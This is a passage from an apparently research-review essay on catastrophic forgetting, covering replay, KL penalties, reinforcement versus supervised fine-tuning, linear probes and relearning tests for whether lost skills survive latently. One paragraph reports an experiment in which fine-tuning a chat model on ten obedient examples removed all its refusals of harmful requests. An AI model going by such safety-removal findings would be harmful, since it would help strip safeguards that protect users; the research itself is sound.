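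They then fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion weights to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get replay data, they gave the model only the marker that opens a text and let it continue. The first three samples were the start of a medical paper, an article about Cinderella and some Python code. Applying the KL penalty to such samples almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. When they instead trained in the ordinary way on another model's pretraining data, forgetting got worse, probably because the model had to learn a second new kind of text.

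Self-generated replay should protect agent models too, as long as enough of the samples are about people and what they believe or want. Marek and colleagues did not test this.

Replay cannot fully prevent forgetting in a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per weight, which would let a model with 6 million weights store roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained such a model on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish with a KL penalty on the old text. The model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. The same model learned Spanish without getting worse at English when it was pretrained on only 20 tokens per weight.

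This is the best behavioural evidence here for real erasure, because the full model failed to keep both languages even when training explicitly rewarded keeping the old one. It also matters in practice, since developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. We can't tell from it which information a full model forgets first, but an agent model that no longer reduces the training loss would be an obvious candidate.

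Marek and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but only up to a point. Beyond that, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed without further reducing forgetting, as the linear model discussed earlier would suggest. Replay made high rates safe, so fine-tuning could finish much sooner. A high learning rate in pretraining also reduced later forgetting. Marek and colleagues cite earlier findings that high rates lead a network to flatter regions of the loss.

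### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce fixed answers from an outside source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on the same prompts. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can.

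Training a model on a new skill can weaken its old ones, so researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. With reinforcement learning, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting, and even small gains in mathematics came with a sharp loss of old skills.

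Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that most tasks have many acceptable answers, and on-policy training settles on answers the model was already likely to give. Suppose a model gives one right answer, A, with probability 0.6, another right answer, B, with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.3. Training that removes the wrong answer but keeps the ratio between the right ones ends at about 0.86 for A and 0.14 for B. Supervised training on demonstrations that always use B ends at 1.0 for B. Both models are now always right, but the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old is 0.36 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the fully successful solution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

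To test this, they took a small network that had learned to label clothing and to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the network could succeed in many ways. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the digits predicted the loss of clothing accuracy with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that a fitted curve explains) of 0.96. The $R^2$ was at most 0.58 for changes in the weights and at most 0.55 for changes in hidden activity. In the language models, the $R^2$ for KL divergence was 0.71.

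Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would change the network's outputs least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the answers a model learns to give rather than from reinforcement learning as such. On science questions, training only on the model's own correct answers performed much like full reinforcement learning, so learning from mistakes did not explain the advantage either.

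Other studies support reinforcement learning's advantage more than they support the law linking forgetting to KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but its correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a correlation that was moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another, though each correlation comes from only six runs.

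Harmon and colleagues challenge the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. Among the reasoning models they tested, the two methods led to similar amounts of forgetting. They suggest that the breadth of the training data matters more than the objective. But their models also differed in starting point, data and amount of training, which could easily have hidden a moderate effect of the method. Shenfeld and colleagues controlled those factors much better, but only in models of modest size. The two results are compatible if reinforcement learning reduces forgetting when everything else is equal but developers' other choices usually matter more.

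Theoretical work supports these findings, though partly because of what it assumes. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds that supervised training on new data alone eventually reduces the probability of the old behaviour to zero, while replay that makes up a share $\lambda$ of the data keeps that probability at $\lambda$. Its version of reinforcement learning keeps the old behaviour without replay, but the training target already includes that behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that, in a simple classifier, supervised training can cause forgetting even when every demonstration is correct, because the model also learns the style of the demonstrations.

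### Skills the agent has no chance to practise

Reinforcement learning protects an old skill much less when an agent has to learn something difficult before it can use that skill again. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied agents that already played the later parts of a task well but seldom or never reached them early in fine-tuning. This is the closest behavioural test of what happens to a skill when the data that would exercise it is missing from further training. A comparable case for a network's model of another agent would be a cooking agent that has to master a new kitchen alone before its partner arrives.

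In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from the first room. While it learned the early rooms, its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started to reach Room 7 again, but did not return to its original level. Agents that also rehearsed the pretrained agent's actions in the later rooms kept a stable success rate there.

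NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, was a less artificial test. The pretrained agent had learned by imitating an expert program and scored just over 5,000 points, but it rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it play worse, and it did not recover. When Wołczyk and colleagues added a KL penalty for departing from the pretrained agent's choices, the score rose to more than 10,000, then a record for neural networks in that setting. Preserving the pretrained skills led to this improvement, so forgetting them had been hurting performance on the new task as well as the old one.

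The penalty's effect depends on the situations where it applies. The successful NetHack penalty acted only on situations the agent met in its own play, and it poorly preserved the ability to solve a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon. Rehearsing the expert's games worked better because they included the puzzle. In Montezuma's Revenge and a robot task, the penalty on the agent's own play failed completely because it made the agent copy the pretrained network in early situations where that network had never learned what to do.

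The puzzle is also nearly an example of an irrelevant skill. Solving it brings no immediate reward, so an agent under ordinary fine-tuning pursued other strategies and lost the ability to solve it, even though the equipment gained by solving it would have helped the agent later.

The robot task shows in the most detail how such a skill is lost. A simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, in that order. The pretrained network could do only the last two. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success at the final stage had fallen to zero, but it still gave a high probability to some of the right actions. By 500,000 steps, those probabilities had collapsed too. A test that measured only success would give the same result at both points, even though the network still had part of the skill at 100,000 steps.

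When the arm succeeded at the final stage again, the network still gave the original actions a lower probability than before, so it had learned a different solution. Over the whole task, fine-tuning was about as slow as training from scratch. Erasure would explain this, and Wołczyk and colleagues also report lasting changes in the network's hidden activity. But the comparison includes time spent learning the first two stages, which were new to both networks, so it does not isolate the savings on the last two.

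## What linear probes find after a skill is lost

Wołczyk and colleagues found traces of a lost skill in the probabilities that a network assigned to its actions. A linear probe can test for such traces in the network's hidden layers.

To define representation forgetting formally, let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activity that an input $x$ produces in a network with weights $\theta$, usually in the last hidden layer. The best linear classifier for the old task is

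$$W_\theta = \arg\min_W \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(W h_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

where the sum runs over old training examples $x$ with correct answers $y$, and $\ell$ is the loss. If $A(\theta)$ is this classifier's accuracy on old-task examples kept aside for testing, representation forgetting is

$$F = A(\theta_{\text{before}}) - A(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

with "before" and "after" referring to the continued training. Each of the two networks gets its own classifier, so $F$ ignores changes like the shifted signals in the animal example.

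### Small losses in absolute terms

Davari and colleagues proposed this measure in 2022 and applied it to image classifiers. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and then on indoor scenes, bird species and flowers in turn. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell heavily, but a probe's accuracy fell much less.

As measured by the probe, ordinary fine-tuning preserved almost as much as two methods designed to prevent forgetting. Learning without Forgetting penalises changes in the network's old outputs, and elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. A strong weight penalty preserved the most but also held back new learning, with the network reaching only 38% on birds, compared with 55% under ordinary fine-tuning.

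The clearest numbers come from CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes, with a separate output layer for each task. The table tracks results on the first task.

| Training method | Network's accuracy after the first task | Network's accuracy after all ten tasks | Probe's accuracy after all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, network four times as wide | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
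| Learning without Forgetting | 82.1% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 82.7% | 52.1% | 74.2% |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 82.4% | 61.3% | 76.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the network's own accuracy by 61 points, but the probe's final accuracy was only 17 points below the network's original score. The training methods also differ less in probe accuracy than in the networks' own accuracy. The networks' final accuracies span about 40 points, and the probes' only 11. Widening the network barely changed its own final accuracy but raised the probe's by nearly 6 points.

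A two-task experiment on CIFAR-10, a simpler image set with ten classes, used probes at several depths to locate the loss. The ResNet's own accuracy on the first five classes fell from about 85% to 64%, while a probe after the last block of layers lost 5.7 points. None of the probes after the five earlier blocks lost much more than 1 point, and the first two gained slightly. Activity after the fifth block had changed a good deal, scoring only 0.31 against its earlier state on a similarity index from 0 to 1, yet the probe there lost just 1.1 points.

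The small gains in the early blocks suggest that a probe measures something besides memory. Davari and colleagues also trained a network with a loss that makes its activity more similar for images of the same class. Over a sequence of 20 tasks, the probe's accuracy on the first task eventually rose, although the network never saw that task's images again. Later tasks must have taught it features that also helped with the first.

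### Forgetting as a share of what the network learned

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, built an objection on this effect. A probe can score well on a task that the network has never learned, because earlier tasks have already supplied useful features. The drop in probe accuracy should therefore be compared with the gain that learning the task produced. They define relative forgetting as

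$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{A_{\text{after learning}} - A_{\text{later}}}{A_{\text{after learning}} - A_{\text{before learning}}}$$

Suppose a task has five classes, so guessing scores 20%. Before the network learns the task, a probe scores 60% because the network can already detect shapes and textures that help with it. The probe scores 70% right after the network learns the task and 61% several tasks later. Learning the task added only 10 points, so a drop of just 9 points means the network has lost 90% of what it learned from the task.

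The network's own output has no such head start, because an untrained output layer performs at chance. Its accuracy might rise from 20% to 70% and then fall to 25%. That 45-point loss is five times the probe's, but it is also 90% of the gain. The contrast that impressed earlier researchers can therefore arise entirely from different starting levels.

Hess and colleagues measured this on MiniImageNet, a smaller set of photos that they divided into 20 tasks of five classes each. They trained a network on 19 tasks in sequence, kept the last for testing, and repeated the experiment with five random divisions. For most tasks, both the representation and the output lost nearly all of their gains within a few further tasks. The first few tasks were exceptions. For the first task, relative forgetting in the representation levelled off after one or two new tasks, while forgetting at the output continued.

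The exceptions might mean that networks retain their first tasks better. Hess and colleagues tested another explanation, that networks learn general features from the first task and relearn them from every later one. For each of nine tasks, they trained a second network on the same sequence without that task. The second network never trained on the omitted task, so a probe's success on that task must come from other training or from the probe itself.

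Right after the first network had learned the task being probed, a probe on it scored 12 to 23 points higher than a probe on the second network. By the end of the sequence, the advantage was 0.1 to 2.3 points. The average over the nine tasks fell from 15.4 points to 1.0. All nine final differences were positive, so a trace of the task may survive, but Hess and colleagues consider the measurement errors too large to tell.

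The lost features would have been useful on new tasks. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and trained one probe on the combined activity of all the copies, which together retain everything it learned. On the held-out task, this probe scored 36.5 points higher than a probe on an untrained network, while a probe on the single, continually trained network scored only 24.9 points higher. The combined activity has many more dimensions, but the conclusion was the same after they reduced it to remove that advantage.

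Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, repeated the central measurement on split CIFAR-100. They trained a ResNet-18 on the tasks in sequence and tracked a probe for the fifth task over five runs. The probe's accuracy jumped when the network learned the task, then quickly fell back to its previous level. This replicates the basic pattern for one task, but does not include the networks trained with a task left out.

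Absolute probe accuracy is the better guide to whether a network could still support an old task, because that doesn't depend on which round of training supplied the features. To measure what the network retains from an earlier round, we need to compare its accuracy with its pre-task level or with that of a network that skipped the task. Relative forgetting becomes unreliable when the gain is small. If a task added only 2 points, a 1-point error in the later score shifts the measured forgetting by half the gain.

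The second question applies to an agent model that later training no longer uses. Features that the new task shares with the old agent model should survive because the new task maintains them, as general visual features did here. The experiments with a task left out suggest that most of the other features disappear from the last hidden layer, even when the old classes are merely absent from the new data. This loss is greater than the overlap formula predicts for weights that only the old task uses, perhaps because few weights in these networks serve a single task.

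This does not show that the skill was erased, which depends on how quickly the network relearns it. The networks were also small image classifiers without the broad pretraining of a language model. Lanzillotta and colleagues found almost no loss in the last hidden layer of pretrained networks, but they measured the absolute drop, so the same objection applies. Hess and colleagues report that even a strong pretrained representation does not always reduce forgetting.

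### Misaligned features and missing ones

A fall in relative probe accuracy measures the size of a loss but gives little information about which features are involved. In simulations where the features are known in advance, Masip and colleagues separately track how well each feature's readout still fits, how much its direction has shrunk, and how much it overlaps with others. Researchers don't have a list of known features for a real network, so they need a substitute.

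Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. The items often correspond to recognisable patterns, such as furry animals or red objects, and the researchers treat each item as a stand-in for a concept. They trained the autoencoder on the activity a task's images produced in a ResNet-18 that had just learned the task. Then they froze the autoencoder and gave it the activity the same images produced after the ResNet had trained on something else.

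Many concepts seemed missing. They might have disappeared, or their directions might have moved so that the frozen autoencoder could no longer detect them. To find out which, Filus and colleagues fitted a linear map from the later activity to the earlier activity on the same training images, much like the alignment map in Kim and colleagues' measure of drift. They then applied the map to test images and counted how many missing concepts the autoencoder could detect again. For concepts that still seemed missing, they trained a classifier to predict from the later activity whether the concept had originally been present in an image.

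The translation brought back a large share of the missing concepts. In a two-task experiment on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photos, it recovered almost all of them when the network had trained with Learning without Forgetting. It also restored most of the lost accuracy of probes trained on the original activity, but not all of it with ordinary fine-tuning, elastic weight consolidation or a replay method. In a sequence of ten tasks, recovery with ordinary fine-tuning and with replay worsened slightly as more tasks followed.

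Recovery was nearly complete where the least accuracy had been lost. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with Learning without Forgetting fell from 91.4% to 90.8% on the first task, while one trained with ordinary fine-tuning fell from 93.3% to 66.9%. In the case closest to catastrophic forgetting, a linear translation explained much of the damage, and Filus and colleagues attribute the rest to limits of the readout and partial loss of task information.

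Filus and colleagues also report that no concept was completely lost, but they count a concept as completely lost only if a classifier's F1 score for it is zero. F1 combines the share of the classifier's "present" answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. If a concept is present in 10% of images and the classifier guesses by coin toss, about 10% of its "present" answers are correct and it finds about half the true cases, so its F1 score is about 0.17. The concept would not count as completely lost, even though the classifier has no information about it. The researchers acknowledge that a very low score may mean the concept is only marginally recoverable.

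### Where in the network the loss occurs

Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, make the stronger claim that forgetting is a failure to access retained information, concentrated at the readout. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, without protection against forgetting. The network's accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero. The accuracy of a probe on the last block fell only from 61.6% to 46.8%, and probes on the first three blocks lost almost no accuracy.

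They then froze the whole network except for its output layer, which they replaced and trained on first-task images. This brought accuracy back to 41.5%, or 76% of the original. That percentage is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives the original accuracy as 63.0%, which would make the recovery 66%. A linear probe on the last block of the same frozen network scored 46.8%, higher than the new output layer, although both are linear classifiers. Such scores can depend on how the researcher trains the classifier.

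Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%, so the network's score of exactly zero probably means it had learned never to choose an old label when all 100 were available. Because that is a failure at the output, we'd expect the probe to score much higher than the network. Trivedi and Melwani also cite saved copies of the network from earlier in training, which still perform their old tasks. But a saved copy doesn't change when the original continues training, so this is no evidence about what the final network retains.

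The paper gives no probe score for the untrained network, before it learned the first task, and relative forgetting depends heavily on that score. The later fall of 14.8 points in the last block would be 36% of what the network had learned if the untrained score was 20%, but 69% if it was 40%.

*Forgetting is Not Erasure* (Chaudhury, 2026) uses part of the old network in place of a fresh classifier. After a network had learned task A and then task B, Chaudhury joined its early layers to the later layers and output layer of a copy saved after task A. He inserted a small correction, called a transport key, between the two parts. In its simplest form, the key rescales and shifts each channel (one of the parallel maps of activity in an image network), and a larger version also mixes channels. He fitted the key to pairs of activity patterns that the two networks produce for the same task A images.

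In the main experiment, each task had 50 classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on task A fell from 75.0% to 39.2% during training on task B. When the networks were joined after the first of four stages, accuracy was 39.0% without a key and 72.1% with one, a recovery of 92% of the loss. The key recovered less when the networks were joined later, so that more of the computation ran through the updated network. Trivedi and Melwani's probes also found the greatest damage at the end of the network, though their network kept far more in the middle.

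| Position in the network | Trivedi and Melwani: probe accuracy on the first task, before and after nine more tasks | Chaudhury: share of lost accuracy recovered by joining here |
|---|---|---|
| First block or stage | 64.5% → 66.7% | 92% |
| Second | 64.0% → 66.3% | 71% |
| Third | 60.5% → 60.3% | 50% |
| Fourth | 61.6% → 46.8% | None |

The failure at the fourth stage is compatible with the probe score of 46.8% on the fourth block, because a probe can learn new weights from labelled examples, while a transport key has to restore the kind of activity that the old output layer was trained on. The two experiments also used different task sizes and numbers of tasks.

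Chaudhury's recoveries are weaker evidence about the updated network than the title of his paper suggests. When the networks are joined after the first stage, all later layers come from the saved copy, which replaces any that were damaged. In a small vision transformer, an image network with the same basic design as a language model, the joined network scored 54.1% without a key and 54.2% with one. The saved layers accounted for practically all of that recovery. The experiment is evidence that usable early features survived, but the updated network may still have lost the later processing that turned them into answers.

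Early features are also the most likely to survive for reasons other than memory. Hess and colleagues note that researchers have often interpreted stable early layers as general detectors that suit many tasks. An edge detector, for example, helps to recognise nearly any object, so training on each new image task maintains it. Its survival shows little about whether features that only the old task needed also survive.

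### What a probe's score needs as a baseline

Chance accuracy is too low a baseline for judging what a network has retained. A stricter baseline is a probe's accuracy on an untrained network of the same design, because random weights preserve some of the input's structure, which a probe can use. If guessing scores 10% and a probe on the untrained network scores 35%, the first 25 points above chance in the trained network's probe score are not evidence of learning.

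A probe can also learn the task itself instead of reading out what the network already represents. To check for this, researchers use a control task, in which they give the examples arbitrary labels that the network had no reason to represent and train the same kind of probe on them. For a probe that predicts a partner's speed in the cooking game, they could assign each partner an arbitrary colour and train a second probe to predict it. If the second probe succeeds, this kind of probe can distinguish individual partners and memorise a label for each, so the first might be predicting speed in the same way. Testing the speed probe on partners left out of its training data would help to rule that out.

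Kozal and colleagues ran into a related problem. They selected training images that a classifier normally gets right only if it trained on them. Probes on networks that had trained on other tasks still classified many of these images correctly. But the probes had trained on images from the same task, so the results could not show what the network had memorised. Kozal and colleagues concluded that studying what a network remembers across a sequence of tasks requires a different method.

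Chaudhury's controls address a similar worry about his transport keys. In a network trained first on CIFAR-10 and then on photos of house numbers, a key at the second stage brought accuracy to 64.4%. A key fitted with mismatched pairs of activity reached 18.4%, close to the network's 15.4% after forgetting. The key therefore depends on a real correspondence between the original and updated networks. This control cannot show whether the updated network's early features came from the old task, because training on house numbers alone might have produced features that a key could use.

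The researcher needs a comparison network that was never taught the old material but is otherwise as similar as possible. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one of the ten classes left out, then froze it and trained a linear probe on all ten. The probe recognised 45.1% of the images from the omitted class, compared with 98.2% for a network that had learned it. Both networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which probably helped, but the networks that matter most in practice are normally pretrained too.

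With that baseline, a probe score of 72% after continued training would mean that about half of the gain from learning the class remained. Comparing the score only with 98% would suggest that nearly three quarters remained. By the same comparison, a score of 45% would look like substantial retention, even though nothing specific to the class might have survived.

The network that never trained on the old task should also go through the same later training, as in the experiments of Hess and colleagues. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the cooking agent keeps its partner model after a long period of training alone. The best comparison is an agent that has only trained alone, for just as long and in the same kitchens. The researcher would show both agents the same recorded games with partners and train a separate probe on each agent. A property can be decodable from a network even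 if no task ever required it, so only the difference in probe accuracy between the first agent and the second counts as memory.

### Decodable information and information the network uses

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a linear classifier can extract the information, not that the network uses it. Suppose a probe reads a partner's speed from the cooking agent's memory with high accuracy, but the agent gives fast and slow partners the same job. The memory may contain the partner's speed without it affecting the agent's choice of job. The probe may also be reading something correlated with speed, such as the number of soups already served, which the agent tracks for another purpose.

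A researcher can test whether the agent uses the information a probe finds by changing the agent's memory state. She shifts it along the probe's direction, from "slow" towards "fast", and leaves the rest unchanged. If the agent then assigns its partner a different job, that direction influences its choice. If the assignment stays the same, either the agent doesn't use the information about speed or it uses a different direction to get it. The shift has to be modest, because activity far outside its normal range could disturb behaviour for unrelated reasons.

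A linear probe can also miss information that the network uses. For example, two units might have the same sign, positive or negative, when a partner is fast and opposite signs when the partner is slow. No weighted sum of the two units separates these cases, so a linear probe performs poorly, but a later layer can recover the speed by combining the units nonlinearly. Filus and colleagues checked for this kind of error by trying a simple nonlinear translation. It did not significantly improve on the linear one, so simple nonlinear encoding probably doesn't explain the information that the linear translation failed to recover.

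After a skill is lost, the useful test is whether the network could use the information again if something removed the obstacle. Chaudhury's joined networks partly meet this test, because trained layers, and not just a new probe, turn the surviving features into correct answers, but those layers come from the old network. Palit and colleagues test this more directly in their simplified model of fact storage, where fine-tuning on new facts pushes the internal states of all the old facts in a common direction. When recall of the old facts was lowest, they removed the part of the first layer's weight change that caused this push. Recall returned almost completely, with the newly trained output weights still in place. As fine-tuning continued, restoring the old average state helped less and less, because each fact's own state had also begun to drift.

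## Recovery by retraining, prompting and weight editing

Recovery tests go further than probes because they show whether the network itself can do the old task again after a little retraining, a different prompt or a small change to its weights. These interventions can also add information, so each needs a check on how much of the recovered skill was already there.

### Savings and the network to compare with

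Savings can be written as a fraction of the original training:

$$\text{savings} = 1-\frac{\text{steps to relearn}}{\text{steps to learn first}}$$

Suppose the cooking agent takes 1,000 training steps to learn to adapt to its partner's speed. It then trains alone until it treats all partners alike, and later takes 300 steps to regain its old score. Its savings are 1 − 300/1,000, or 70%.

Savings of 70% don't show that the agent kept any of its partner model, since practice at moving around kitchens and timing soup would help any agent learn to work with a partner. As with probes, the researcher needs a second agent that had the same general training but never learned to adapt to a partner. If the second agent learns to adapt in 500 steps, general skills account for savings of 50%. The first agent's 300 steps are 40% fewer than that (1 − 300/500), and only this 40% is specific to the old skill.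 If the second agent also took 300 steps, the partner model would count as erased despite the 70% savings.

The result also depends on the learning rate and on the score that counts as relearning the skill, so both agents need the same settings. A network might regain most of its old score in a few steps but need many more to regain the rest, and a single step count would hide this difference.

### Old associations that return

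In 1989, Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks quickly relearned what they had forgotten. This was an early sign that catastrophic forgetting might be partly a loss of access to knowledge the network still holds, although features useful for many tasks could also speed up relearning.

A network's recall of old associations can also improve without retraining on them. Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, showed that training a network on a new, unrelated set of associations usually improves its imperfect recall of an old set. They attribute this to the high dimensionality of weight space, so they expect it in many types of network. *Free-Lunch Learning* proves that in networks that spread each association over many weights, relearning some partly forgotten associations tends to bring back others.

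A linear model shows how retraining on a few associations can partly restore others. Let $w_0$ be weights that store a set of associations, and let random damage $v$ move them to $w_0+v$. Retraining on a few of the associations changes the weights only along the inputs of those few. Because $w_0$ also gets those associations right, retraining until the model does so removes exactly the part of $v$ that lies along their inputs. This brings the weights closer to $w_0$, which helps the other associations wherever their inputs overlap with the retrained ones. With 100 weights and 20 retrained associations, all with random inputs, the squared error on the others falls by 20% on average.

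Training on unrelated material replaces the damage along the new inputs with whatever change the new answers require. In this model, old recall improves on average if that change is smaller than the damage it replaces. Ordinary continued training does its damage in particular directions, so the result may differ there. Still, a partly forgotten skill can come back without anyone training for it, which matters for the safety worries about latent agent models.

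### Brief retraining of language models

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, ran relearning tests with the control needed to measure savings. Most of their models were small transformers, the type of network used in language models, trained on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Each string came with an instruction, such as to count how often the letter a occurs. They then fine-tuned the models to count only b. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by still counting a and adding one.

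Models often took this shortcut when counting b's had been rare in pretraining, and their answers no longer gave the number of a's. If fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill but worsened performance on the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition on top of an intact skill a wrapper. They needed examples of the old task to choose the neurons, but deleting neurons cannot teach a network to count, so the ability to count a's must have survived in the fine-tuned weights.

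For the relearning test, they fine-tuned models for 10,000 steps and then retrained them to count a. The comparison models, which had learned to count b in pretraining but never a, reached perfect accuracy only after 4,500 steps, and only at the higher of two learning rates. Models that had practised b often in pretraining did well at counting a again within 100 to 1,000 steps, a savings of roughly 78% or more relative to the comparison models. Where b had been rare, relearning took about 3,000 steps, a savings of about 33%.

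The difference probably arose because a model that could already count b mainly had to use that skill more, whereas the others had to turn their count of a into a count of b. If agent models behave the same way, an objective that repurposes one may damage it more than an objective that ignores it.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on models that write simple children's stories. They pretrained the models to include features such as plot twists on request, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then retrained them to write twists again. The control had learned from stories without twists. Before retraining, four of the six fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories, so the fairest comparison is between the control and the two models that started at the same level.

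| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuned model | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Second fine-tuned model | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both fine-tuned models recovered faster than the control, which caught up by the end. Nearly all the percentages Jain and colleagues report are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each may rest on as few as 16 stories. The loss curves are firmer evidence, with the fine-tuned models' loss on stories with twists falling within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached. Knowledge that developers have tried to remove from models has also often proved recoverable.

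#### Retraining on one half and testing on the other

A relearning test can also check for information that is not in the retraining data. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a language model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They taught it to answer questions about these people with nearly 100% accuracy, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps on the new questions, accuracy on the old ones fell to about 10%.

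Zheng and colleagues tested what the model still knew by training saved copies from throughout the run for one pass on half of the old questions, then testing them on the other half. No question in the first half contains an answer from the second, so a model that had lost the knowledge would score close to zero. The copies saved during the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%. An answer had to be completely correct to count toward these scores but needed only a correct first token to count toward the 10%, so the comparison if anything understates the recovery.

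Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost what they call task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task. An analysis of the weight changes supports this conclusion. The first 150 steps of training on the new people changed the weights in much the same directions as learning the old question task had, which suggests that those steps undid that learning. Freezing the lowest layers during the new training raised the final accuracy on old questions from 11% to 44% without hurting performance on the new task. Replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%.

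This is strong evidence of latent retention, but it doesn't measure savings, because one pass through half of such a large question set is a lot of retraining. The setting also favoured retention, because the model had learned its facts very thoroughly and the initial learning rate for fine-tuning was 200 times lower than for pretraining. However, Zheng and colleagues report spurious forgetting under other learning rates too.

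The design transfers only partly to agent models, because a network could learn from some stories about false beliefs how to handle others, whereas a birthday has to be memorised. A researcher who retrained a network on stories about moved objects and tested it on stories about misleading labels would therefore still need a control network that had never learned to track beliefs.

Zheng and colleagues' safety experiment has a similar weakness. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, on ten examples that taught it to obey every request. The share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to zero. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought that share back to about 99%. None of the ten came from the original safety data, so the recovery was general. But refusing is a simple response, and how much of the recovery counts as savings depends on how quickly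 a model without safety training would learn to refuse from the same ten examples.

### What a changed prompt can show

Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so any skill it brings out comes from the fine-tuned network or from the prompt. Palit and colleagues cite Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) for evidence that a different prompt can restore capabilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed from language models. Worked examples had the same effect on a smaller scale in Harmon and colleagues' code-trained models, where they reduced forgetting.

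Researchers can estimate how much the prompt itself contributes by giving it to a model that never learned the skill. A prompt that avoids the trained question is a better test. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to answer "almond milk", the pitcher's actual contents, when asked what Noor believes is in the pitcher. If the model continues the story by having Noor tell a customer with a nut allergy that the drink is safe, it probably still represents her false belief, and the fine-tuning only changed how it answers one kind of question. Even if no prompt works, the skill may still be there, since researchers can try only a few of the possible prompts.

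### Facts that return while new training continues

Old facts can even come back without any intervention. Palit and colleagues saw a model's recall of old facts collapse, partly recover and then erode. They pretrained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. For each question, such as where someone was born, they split the possible answers into two halves and used one for group A and the other for group B. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers came only from group B's half.

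In a version with the usual feedforward layers, recall of A's facts started near 100%, fell to 53% by step 30, climbed to 93% and then slowly declined to 75%. Recall of B's facts barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts did not collapse but declined gradually to 94% after 1,000 steps.

#### Why all the old facts move together

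Palit and colleagues explain this with their simplified network for fact storage, which links a key to an answer for each fact. A key is a vector that stands for the question, for example where a certain person was born. All keys have a part in common, because the questions resemble one another:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the shared part, $e_i$ is a random part specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how similar the keys are. The first layer turns each key into a hidden state $h_i=W_1k_i$. After a normalisation step, the second layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the possible answers.

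Let $\delta_b$ be the gradient of new fact $b$'s loss with respect to its hidden state, which plays the role of an error. Training on $n_B$ new facts moves the hidden state of an old fact $a$ at the rate

$$\dot h_a=-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_b (k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b\;\approx\;-\alpha\,\bar\delta_B$$

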